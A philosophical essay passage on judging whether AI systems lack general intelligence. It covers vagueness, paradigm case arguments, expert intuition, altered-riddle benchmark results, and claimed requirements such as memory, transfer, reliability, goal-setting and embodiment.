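Most others reject the premise that no small step makes a difference. The logician George Boolos pointed out that this premise implies more than it seems to. For example, the premise that a child is always still a child one day later implies that if a day-old baby is a child, so is a person 36,500 days old, and nobody would believe that if asked directly.

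Supervaluationists reject the premise because every complete sharpening has a last negative case. With *w* = 0, the improving system starts at 30 and reaches 50 at step 2,000. It reaches 50 at step 2,500 with equal weights and at step 3,000 with *w* = 1. The system is therefore a clear negative case before step 2,000 and a clear positive one from step 3,000. In between, the verdict depends on the weights. Every sharpening has a crossing point, but no step is the crossing point on all of them. An epistemicist would say that one step is the crossing point and that we can't know which.

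People reason this way about real machines. Someone may argue that each new version of a program must lack general intelligence because it is barely better than the last, which plainly lacked it. She may be right many times in a row, but not indefinitely if the improvements continue towards a clear positive case. She needs to judge each system on its own abilities, not just its resemblance to the previous one. The same goes for an enthusiast who argues that a system must have general intelligence because it is barely worse than a person.

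According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Diana Raffman hypothesised in 1994 that a person who switches category partway through such a series also becomes inclined to reclassify some of the items just before the switch. If so, somebody who comes to accept that a system is generally intelligent may also start to think that the previous version was, although that version hasn't changed.

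### Higher-order vagueness

In the example, the clear negative cases end exactly at step 1,999. This precision is artificial, because it depends on counting every weighting from 0 to 1 as admissible. A weighting of 0 ignores the first ability, which is hardly reasonable. If *w* must be between 0.1 and 0.9, the clear negative cases continue until step 2,099. But there is no obvious reason to set the limit at 0.1 instead of 0.05 or 0.15, so there is no sharp line between the clear cases and the borderline ones either.

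Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Fine observes that if James has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case of a bald man. Epistemicists can describe a parallel in terms of knowledge. The judge in the earlier example could know that a system lacks C if it scored below 45. If the same 5-point margin applies to judgments about her own knowledge, she can know that she knows this only for scores below 40. If a system scores 43, she may know that it lacks C without being able to know that she knows.

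Wright regards higher-order vagueness as an illusion, and doubters point out that people never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid such phrases only because the phrases are confusing. Mark Sainsbury concludes, more radically, that vague terms have no boundaries at all. He compares falling under a vague term to being attracted to a magnetic pole rather than fitting into a pigeonhole.

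If higher-order vagueness is real, "plainly lacks general intelligence" has doubtful cases of its own. The calculator would still be a clear negative case, since it is nowhere near the doubtful ones, but nobody could give a complete list of the clear cases. A critic judging a system close to the doubtful cases may be unable to tell whether it plainly lacks general intelligence.

### The paradigm case argument

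In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to refute sceptics by pointing to clear positive cases. This became known as the paradigm case argument. Chen and his colleagues reason in a related way when they treat people as clear examples of general intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* distinguishes two versions of the argument.

Norman Malcolm, an American student of Wittgenstein, published his in 1942. Suppose a philosopher denies that time exists. To understand her own claim, she has to understand words like "after", and Malcolm thought that people could learn such words only by being acquainted with events that really do come after others. So there must be such events, and time exists. The British philosopher Antony Flew used a different version to defend free will. In its mature form it has two premises:

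1. Some men marry the women they want to marry, without threats or pressure.
2. Such marriages are paradigm cases of acting freely.

It follows that some people act freely. Flew supports the second premise with facts about language. For example, we would use just these cases to explain the phrase "of his own free will". Susan Stebbing and J. O. Urmson argued similarly that there are solid objects.

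The negative counterpart would be that a calculator must lack general intelligence because it is just the sort of thing people use to explain what lacking general intelligence means. If this argument worked, nobody could coherently doubt that a calculator lacks general intelligence, but it shares most of the positive argument's serious problems.

Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, objects that the paradigm-case argument would prove that miracles have happened, since "miracle" is a meaningful word. But people can learn the word from a definition or from imagined events. The negative version of the argument mostly escapes this objection because it doesn't need any positive cases to exist. An ordinary sunrise is plainly not a miracle, whether or not any miracles have ever happened.

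Another of his examples is more damaging to the negative version. You can't teach somebody the word "spy" by pointing to spies, because a spy's job is largely to avoid looking like one. A successful spy looks like a clear negative case. A system may likewise have a capability that it isn't currently showing. We can rule this out for a calculator because we know how it works. When we don't know how a system works, the fact that it seems to clearly lack a capability is weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

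Watkins ends with a dilemma. If a word's paradigm cases define it, then applying the word to them is an uninformative tautology. If they only illustrate it, then calling them genuine instances is informative but could be wrong. The same dilemma applies to negative cases. If "lacks general intelligence" partly means "is like a calculator", then saying that a calculator lacks general intelligence gives no information about calculators. A defender should accept that the verdict could be revised and support it with evidence, such as the fact that a calculator can do only arithmetic.

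*Paradigm-Case Argument* (Donnellan, 1967) distinguishes what people call X from what really is X. Perhaps everybody once agreed that the Earth was flat, and they were all wrong. This was also a mistake about a negative case, since they would have taken the Earth for a clear example of something that isn't round. Donnellan also imagines a sceptic at the zoo who grants that the animals look like elephants but insists that they are camels with padding and false noses. The sceptic understands the word "elephant" perfectly well, so facts about its meaning can't refute him, and someone would have to examine the animals.

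Malcolm answered examples of this sort by separating mistakes about the facts from mistakes about words. He claimed only that what people ordinarily call a thing is correct provided they have the facts right. This is plausible, but it means that agreement can't guarantee a verdict unless the judges' factual beliefs are true. Suppose everybody agrees that a program lacks general intelligence because they believe it looks up every answer in a stored list. If it actually works out its answers, their agreement gives the verdict little support. The verdict on a calculator is secure because the beliefs behind it are easy to check.

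Urmson thought the argument had limits. Words like "good" express approval as well as sorting things into groups, so a critic can accept that the apples we call good differ from those we call bad and still ask whether our standards are right. "Intelligent" is often a term of praise too. The way people use the word might show that they distinguish intelligent things from others, but not that they draw the line in the right place or that the distinction deserves the importance they give it. Donnellan does allow that when people independently agree in their judgments, they must be marking some real distinction.

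### When competent judges disagree

People can agree and be wrong, and their disagreement might also be misleading. Suppose two judges know the scores of the system at (95, 10). One sets *w* at 0.3 and gets 35.5, and the other sets it at 0.7 and gets 69.5. Neither has made an error, so their disagreement reflects a real lack of clarity. For the system at (20, 30), they get 27 and 23, and agree that it lacks C.

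But people can also disagree about clear cases. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Malcolm, Jones and Smith glimpse an animal in some bushes. Jones thinks it is a wolf and Smith thinks it is a fox. When it comes out, Jones sees that it is a fox. It was a clear case of a fox all along, but he lacked information. If they had both seen it well, agreed on all its features and still disagreed about what to call it, at least one of them would have been wrong about the meaning of a word. Disagreement therefore counts against a case's clarity only when the judges have the same facts and use the term competently.

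Philosophers also dispute what people should do once they accept that a case is borderline. Wright and Stewart Shapiro hold that competent speakers can classify such a case in opposite ways without either being at fault. Raffman similarly thinks that a vague word has many permissible stopping places. If two people consider ballerinas from oldest to youngest, one may stop using "old" at 33 and the other at 32, and neither is mistaken.

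The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that borderline cases are not like optional spellings. A professor who writes "judgment" doesn't lose confidence on learning that "judgement" is also acceptable. But if he has called Martha a woman and learns that she is younger than she looks, and only a borderline case, he will take it back. If this is right, a critic who accepts that a system is borderline should stop asserting that it lacks general intelligence. If Wright and Shapiro are right, she can keep asserting it, but she can't claim that people who say the opposite are mistaken.

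We should judge a dissenter's competence by whether he classifies the undisputed cases correctly and knows the relevant facts, not by whether he agrees with us. Someone who insists that a calculator is generally intelligent fails this test, so his dissent doesn't make the calculator a doubtful case. Chen and his colleagues pass at least the first part, as do critics who accept that people have general intelligence and calculators lack it. Their persistent disagreement is evidence that language models are not clear negative cases that anyone competent can simply recognise. This evidence isn't conclusive, because one side may have a false belief about how the models work, or the models may turn out to lack something that general intelligence requires.

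## The comparison with recognising a misapplied skill

People often defend the judgment that a system lacks intelligence by comparing it to noticing that somebody is doing something badly. Most passengers couldn't define good driving, but they know something is wrong when the driver brakes hard at every green light. Someone who speaks French and English can tell without a theory of translation that "apple of earth" is a bad translation of "pomme de terre", which means "potato". A chess player can see that giving away a queen for nothing is bad play, even if she can't say what good play is in general. Similarly, the reasoning goes, we can see that a system lacks intelligence without defining intelligence.

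This is a common way of reasoning in conversation, and *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, comes close to it in print. Its author told a language model to change some code. The model followed the instructions exactly, but when asked afterwards whether the change was a good idea, it said no. The author remarks that an intelligent hairdresser wouldn't give you exactly the haircut you asked for and then tell you that you look awful. The author says we all know intuitively that GPT-5 lacks something, although nobody has defined it precisely. *What do we mean by the word 'Intelligence'?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on direct recognition, without the comparison to a skill. It applies Justice Stewart's standard to AI and suggests that one might reasonably conclude "I don't see it".

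The hairdresser is an odd example of incompetence, because he cuts hair very well. His mistake was to go ahead without warning the customer.

### Doing something badly and doing it in the wrong place

Misapplying a skill can mean carrying it out badly, as when a pianist hits wrong notes, or carrying it out well where it doesn't belong, as when a pianist plays a wedding march perfectly at a funeral.

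Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, describes a chatbot playing hangman badly. The chatbot had to think of a word and say whether it contained each letter the player guessed. The player tried A, E, I, O, U and Y, and the chatbot replied that the word contained none of them. It then revealed the word, "schmaltziness". It had made the same mistake once before. It is hard to tell what the chatbot lacked. Perhaps it couldn't spell the word, or perhaps it had nowhere to keep a secret word between messages and made one up at the end, a problem that a person with no memory and no paper would share.

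A skill performed well but misapplied seems to be better evidence of missing understanding than a failed attempt. Suppose an examiner asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a student writes a perfect proof that the square root of two is irrational. He clearly isn't too tired or nervous to produce a proof. Most likely, he memorised one and didn't understand what the question required. He may just have misread it, so the examiner would want to see whether he does it again.

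### Altered riddles

Researchers test language models for this kind of mistake by changing a famous riddle so that the famous answer no longer fits. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle. Nine language models solved 84.9% of the originals but 50.7% of the altered versions, while a hundred people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

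Memory seems to explain much of this. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. If the models had worked out each answer from scratch, remembering the original should not have made the easier version harder.

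However, scores varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86.0% of the altered riddles, which is better than the human average, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.6%. None of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and this probably affected their scores. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models on 149 altered puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7%, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length first, solved 29.5%.

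*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used 97 puzzles, including one about whether all the chameleons on an island can end up the same colour. The island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can't all end up the same colour, because each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by 3. For one colour to take over, the other two must both fall to zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of 3. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

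The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it did so by working through the original proof and finding that the contradiction no longer arose, without mentioning the pairing. The final answer alone would not reveal the misplaced method. Ten models did worse on trivial versions like this one than on the originals, with o3 falling from 87.6% to 74.2%.

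Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles without changing their logic. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who switch teams. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore do some of the reasoning they had failed to do when the wording matched a famous puzzle. An altered riddle can show that a model uses an ability unreliably without showing that the ability is absent.

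People also ask models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The sensible answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports that six of seven openly available models preferred walking when the car wash was 100 metres away. The six switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Walking short distances is a sound rule, but it doesn't apply when the purpose of the trip is to move the car.

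Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps. The best of twelve models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that had trapped a model, so this figure doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. One model, GLM-5.1, identified the problem but went ahead anyway on 44% of the questions. When Wu and colleagues followed up such cases by asking about the relevant fact on its own, the models often answered correctly. They conclude that the models had the competence but didn't use it. A critic can reply that knowing when a fact matters is a large part of intelligence.

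People also misapply their skills. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring out enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several problems that needed this method, he gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. The old method gives 42. Many people failed to see that they could just fill the 28-unit jar and pour off 3, although people who hadn't practised the long method found this easy. Their failure doesn't show that they couldn't subtract 3 from 28. A model would differ from them if it failed to adapt across many kinds of problem, or after someone had pointed out the mistake.

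### Knowing how without being able to say how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known defence of judging skill without a definition. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguishes knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. A person can know that bishops move diagonally and still play chess badly. Ryle denies that acting intelligently always requires consulting a rule first. If it did, there would be an infinite regress, because people can consult a rule well or badly, so consulting it intelligently would require consulting another rule, and so on.

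Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they reject. The boy can't recite the rules, but he normally makes only permitted moves and protests when his opponent makes a forbidden one. For Ryle, this is enough to show that he knows how to play. Recognising a mistake is therefore part of the skill, and the boy can do it before he can define anything. Ryle also contrasts habits, in which each performance copies the last, with intelligent practices, which people adjust as they go. Giving the old answer to an altered riddle looks like habit in this sense.

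The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. His example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) was that we can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how. This ability is real, but eyewitnesses sometimes identify the wrong person with complete confidence. They can't check their judgment by examining their reasons, because they don't know what their reasons are.

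Native speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Most English speakers accept "She gave the library a book" but find "She donated the library a book" wrong, and few could state a rule that explains the difference. Linguists treat such reactions as important but fallible evidence. For example, many people reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", which is grammatical and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.

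The comparison with grammar makes judgments about machines look more secure than they are. English grammar depends largely on what English speakers accept, so they could hardly all be wrong about whether an ordinary sentence is grammatical. But people could all be wrong about whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar task, because that doesn't depend on what anybody accepts.

Crispin Wright, in *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule-Following*, observes that people apply words such as "red" and "bald" immediately. He finds it incredible that they do so by working through a long series of partial definitions. He also imagines a society in which priests know what "more than six feet tall" really means, while their acolytes learn to use the phrase only by eye and carry on after the priests die out. Wright uses this story to press epistemicists to explain why we don't know the rules that supposedly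 govern our words, but it also shows what training by eye can achieve, since the acolytes would still be right about a seven-foot man. But if their judgments gradually drifted, nobody would be left who could correct them.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman long studied mistakes in intuitive judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked well, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict outcomes reliably, and the judge must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, however experienced they are. Kahneman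 and Klein add that a judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

One of their examples is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers who interviewed them later identified the signs they were using, and a few of these were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse with excellent intuitions about adults could have confidently misjudged the babies.

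Judges of machine intelligence may be in that nurse's position. They have spent their lives judging people, with plenty of feedback. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised an answer, for example, can check by asking another question. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that this isn't so for AI. An adult who recommended walking to the car wash would probably struggle with advanced mathematics too, but the same inference about a language model could be badly wrong.

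A critic who wrongly says that a model lacks general intelligence also gets no feedback on that verdict, whereas a chess player who misjudges a position may lose the game. The critic can get feedback on narrower predictions, such as whether a model will give a riddle's original answer after the riddle has been altered. A programmer who works with one model every day might become very good at predicting its errors, although she would have to start learning again when its developers replaced it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, intuitions about where a model will fail deserve more trust than the intuition that it isn't intelligent.

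### Slips, unqualified judges and unfamiliar methods

Experts sometimes make terrible mistakes. In 2006 the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, overlooked a threat of checkmate in one move while playing the program Deep Fritz. Someone who had seen only that move would have concluded that he could barely play. One error can show that a performance was bad, but only a pattern of errors can show that the skill is absent. Ryle similarly says that to find out whether a bull's-eye was luck, we watch the marksman shoot again when the wind has changed or the target has moved. Fascendini and colleagues put each riddle to each model ten times, so occasional slips can't explain their results. But a pattern confined to riddles is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

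The comparison also assumes that the judge can recognise the mistake, which can be much easier than doing the job properly. Ryle thought that a competent critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew, but this seems too strong, since a diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty. Some mistakes do take more knowledge to recognise. A person who speaks no French can't tell whether a translation from French is accurate, only whether the English sounds odd. Similarly, anyone can see what is wrong with walking to a car wash to get a car washed, but if a model writes a long proof in a field that the judge doesn't know, she can't tell whether it is nonsense or beyond her. Judges who rely on errors they can recognise will therefore notice a model's failures at easy tasks more readily than its successes at difficult ones.

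Even highly qualified judges can mistake an unfamiliar method for an error. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played in that position. One commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move. In the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo made several more moves that looked like mistakes. These were mistakes, and it lost. Experts could not tell the good move from the bad ones by their sense that something was wrong, but they could by seeing how the rest of each game went.

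Researchers can make the same error when they score a test. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer to each riddle, but found that some unexpected answers were logically valid. For example, the cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have a horse called Sunday. They accepted such answers in their main results, and models still did much worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. The best way to avoid mistaking an unfamiliar method for a failure is to check whether an answer works, rather than whether a person would give it.

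### Recognising flight without defining it

If people can recognise a missing ability without a definition, they should be able to recognise a growing one too. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, reports such an argument from a talk by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. The Wright brothers went from gliders to powered flights of tens of feet, and within a few years to flights of tens of miles, without needing to define flying. Sceptics could have questioned whether the early machines really flew, since birds stayed up longer and had finer control, but nobody doubts that a modern airliner flies. Sohl-Dickstein thinks we can see AI improving in the same way, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

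The example also shows the danger of judging by familiar cases. Someone who had seen only birds fly might have taken an aeroplane's fixed wings for a design error. But flight is unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether a machine is in the air and measure how far it goes. People disagree about what measurement would show general intelligence.

People can also see progress without knowing how much further there is to go. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI research, compared its successes to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber can measure every foot he gains, but the tree does not reach the moon. Sohl-Dickstein's argument supports the claim that models are improving, and a critic can accept that claim while denying that they have general intelligence.

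Vastola finds the argument reasonable but still wants a working definition. He thinks trying to write one clarifies what we are looking for and helps separate questions we can act on from purely philosophical ones. He also complains about critics who define intelligence as whatever AI can't yet do. Someone who relies on recognising mistakes can easily do the same. When a new model solves the altered riddles, she can find another mistake and feel just as sure as before. She can guard against this by saying in advance which errors would count as evidence that intelligence is missing, and what she would conclude if a model stopped making them.

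## Ruling a capability out by one missing requirement

A critic who relies on spotting mistakes can always find another one. She has a stronger argument if she can name something that the capability requires and show that the system doesn't have it. If C is the capability, N the requirement and S the system, the argument is:

1. C requires N.
2. S lacks N.
3. Therefore S lacks C.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, and neither premise contains a definition of C. For example, readers disagree about what makes a novel great, but a great novel has to contain words, so a blank notebook isn't one.

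In a disputed case, the critic's main task is to show that C requires N. Anything that has C without N refutes that premise. For general intelligence, people are the obvious place to look for a counterexample, since nearly everyone accepts that people have it. If somebody lacks N and is still plainly intelligent, N isn't necessary. The critic could answer that machines need N even though people don't, but she would have to explain why.

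N must also mean the same thing in both premises. "Reliable" can mean never making a mistake or being right much more often than chance. Language models are not reliable in the strong sense, and general intelligence probably requires reliability in the weak sense, but it doesn't follow that language models lack general intelligence.

A requirement for building something can also differ from a requirement for being that thing. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that researchers must solve to build AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. People who are blind from birth have general intelligence but never learn from video, so learning from video can't be part of what general intelligence is, even though researchers may have to solve it to build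 AGI.

### Learning and remembering from experience

Critics of language models most often name memory as the missing requirement. The blog post *Continual Learning* says that a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week lacks "the most basic substrate of intelligence". Others care more about how quickly a system learns. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* mentions the view that true intelligence is more or less the ability to learn from little experience, as people do when they learn to drive in a few dozen hours.

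The best-known counterexample is Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. For the remaining 55 years of his life, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. Yet he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test in 1955, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords. Hardly anyone would say he had stopped being generally intelligent.

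Molaison's case doesn't show that a mind could manage with no lasting learning at all, because he could still learn some things. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. He also needed other people to look after him. A critic can also point out that he had learned a great deal before his operation, but this is a weaker objection, because a language model has also learned a great deal during training. Storing new facts is necessary for much of what people use their intelligence for, but apparently a person can be intelligent without being able to do it.

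The critic can instead require only that an intelligent system be able to learn something from experience, even if what it learns lasts no longer than a conversation. This weaker requirement is much harder to deny, but language models meet it. A model can follow a rule or use an invented word that its user explained a few minutes earlier.

### The zero for memory in *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks and colleagues make memory a requirement by definition. They score ten abilities, worth ten points each, which they took from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

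| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

To test memory storage, an examiner tells the model something in one session and asks about it in a new one. For example, the examiner might show the model pictures of cartoon aliens with their names, then ask it to name them after another 48 hours' worth of experiences. Or a user might ask the model to always use the Oxford comma and check a week later whether it still does. The examiner must switch off external tools such as internet search.

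Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, so every ability on their list is a necessary condition. Molaison would not have met this standard either. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept that because they set out to describe a "highly proficient" well-educated adult, not the minimum for general intelligence. But a critic can't conclude from a score below 100% that a system lacks general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

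One objection to the zero is that the test's rules guarantee it. GPT-5's weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, do not change while people use it. If the examiner also starts a new session and removes every tool, the model can retain nothing from earlier sessions. The zero correctly describes the model without tools or earlier sessions, but anyone who knew how the model worked could have predicted it without running the test.

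Hendrycks and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that tools hide weaknesses. They use the term "capability contortions" for when a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For instance, a model can reread a long record of earlier work instead of remembering it, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when the work lasts for weeks. These methods do have limits, but a tester could measure them without banning the methods. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. They tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, which looks like using a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic.

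Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a similar case in 1998. Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Many philosophers disagree, but someone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers can't dismiss a model's files merely because they are stored outside its weights.

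In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers the claim that models are already intelligent enough for AGI and need only the right surrounding software. He replies that if nobody has built that software, we don't yet have AGI. This seems fair, but by the same reasoning, once somebody has built the software, a tester should let the model use it.

### What models can remember now

No later scores on this scale seem to exist. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a paper from that November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), used the scores from their original table. Todd guessed in 2026 that GPT-5.4, if it had software for carrying out long tasks, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he doubted that it would reach 100%. The 57% figure is therefore the score of a model from 2025 and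 shouldn't be quoted as the score of a current one.

Models can already use tools to keep information from one session to the next. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives published results of 68% to 85% for memory systems on LongMemEval, which tests whether a system can recall facts hidden in a series of earlier conversations. The test covers only facts stated outright, so a system could do well without having learned to do anything new.

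Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published research in November 2026 on models that keep notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files in about ten thousand steps and won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, wrote ten files in the same number of steps and won four badges. Fable 5 wrote down strategies and lessons, but not facts it could read off the screen.

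In another run, Claude wrote in its notes that a building was east of a mountain when it was west of it. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then had Claude review its notes between sessions. Claude compared them with the log of what had happened, corrected the mistake, and reached the next city in just under two thousand steps. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Claude organised about 350,000 company documents into a reference work. Using the reference work raised a model's score on a 25-question test from 13% to 48%, so the model still missed about half.

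Changing the weights is harder. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps but thought lasting memory would require a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on *A Definition of AGI*, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 at 50%. Such a model would need more than half the marks for memory storage even if it scored perfectly on everything else. When the newsletter AI Frontiers reshared *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja added that newer models had made him more confident.

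Google researchers described one possible method in October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model periodically stops taking input, transfers what it has learned into fresh weights, and then practises on examples it generates itself. In one test it learned to translate into several new languages in turn and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. This is a research result, not a feature of an available product.

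A critic who says intelligence requires memory therefore has to define memory. If she means keeping new information in some form, a model with a notes folder has it. If she means storing experience in the weights, the models people use today mostly lack it, but she has to explain why intelligence depends on where a system stores what it learns. She could say that notes don't produce new skills as practice does. That would be a good reason if it's true, which can be checked with results like those from Pokémon.

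### Transfer to new domains

General intelligence includes competence at new tasks, so almost by definition it requires some ability to transfer knowledge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that "the ability to cope with new things" is what would make an artificial intelligence general. Everyone who is plainly intelligent has this ability to some degree.

People can lack a good deal of adaptability, however. In one of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use, a person sorts cards by a rule she has to work out from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. GPT-5 got no credit for this kind of adaptation. But in 1963 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that patients with frontal lobe damage often kept using the old rule, and such patients can have normal scores on intelligence tests. A critic has to say how much adaptability intelligence requires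 without excluding these patients.

If she asks for only a modest amount, it is hard to show that current models lack it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Marcus warned in 2023 that nobody can tell how new a task is to a model without knowing what was in its training data. This is a reason to doubt a high score, but not evidence that the model would fail at a genuinely new task.

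### Reliability

Marcus also argues that AGI must be reliable. He says people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, and AGI shouldn't get arithmetic wrong either. Reliability is a sensible thing to want from a machine, but general intelligence doesn't require it, because the people in his example are intelligent even though they make mistakes. Reliability isn't sufficient for intelligence either, since the calculator is reliable without being intelligent.

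His more careful version, which asks for reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", is more plausible. Someone who is right only as often as a guesser can't do the task, so every ability involves some reliability. But it then makes more sense to ask how reliable a system is at each kind of task than to treat reliability as a separate requirement. Reliability also varies between models. Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that GPT-5 made up an answer to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's models did so far less often and came close to the human rate.

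### Setting one's own goals

A system that waits for instructions seems to lack something that every healthy adult has. Todd quotes a 2007 definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition requires a system to pursue goals, but not to choose them.

In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who had lost almost all initiative after damage to structures deep in the brain. Left alone, they might sit for hours doing nothing, and they said their minds were empty. They could still do tasks they were given, and some had normal scores on intelligence tests. A critic who says that these patients still had the capacity to form goals, and that the damage only stopped them from using it, would have to show that a language model lacks that capacity. The fact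 that the model waits for instructions would not be enough to show this.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that *A Definition of AGI* leaves out autonomous action but doesn't state whether doing well when prompted is enough. Two people could read the same score and disagree about whether Laplane's patients, or a chatbot, meet the standard.

### A body

Some philosophers, including Hubert Dreyfus, have argued that human understanding depends on having a body. People learn what "heavy" means by lifting things, and much of what we know about a room is how to move around it.

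The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had severe cerebral palsy from birth and could not speak or control his limbs. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead, and his autobiography won a major British literary prize. His case shows that general intelligence doesn't require skilled movement, even while a person is growing up. He could see, hear and feel, so his case doesn't show that intelligence could exist without a body.

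No person can show that general intelligence is possible without a body, because everyone has one. It doesn't follow that a body is necessary. Every generally intelligent being we know of also has blood, and few people think that intelligence requires blood. To show that a body is different, someone has to explain what it contributes to intelligence and why nothing else could contribute the same thing.

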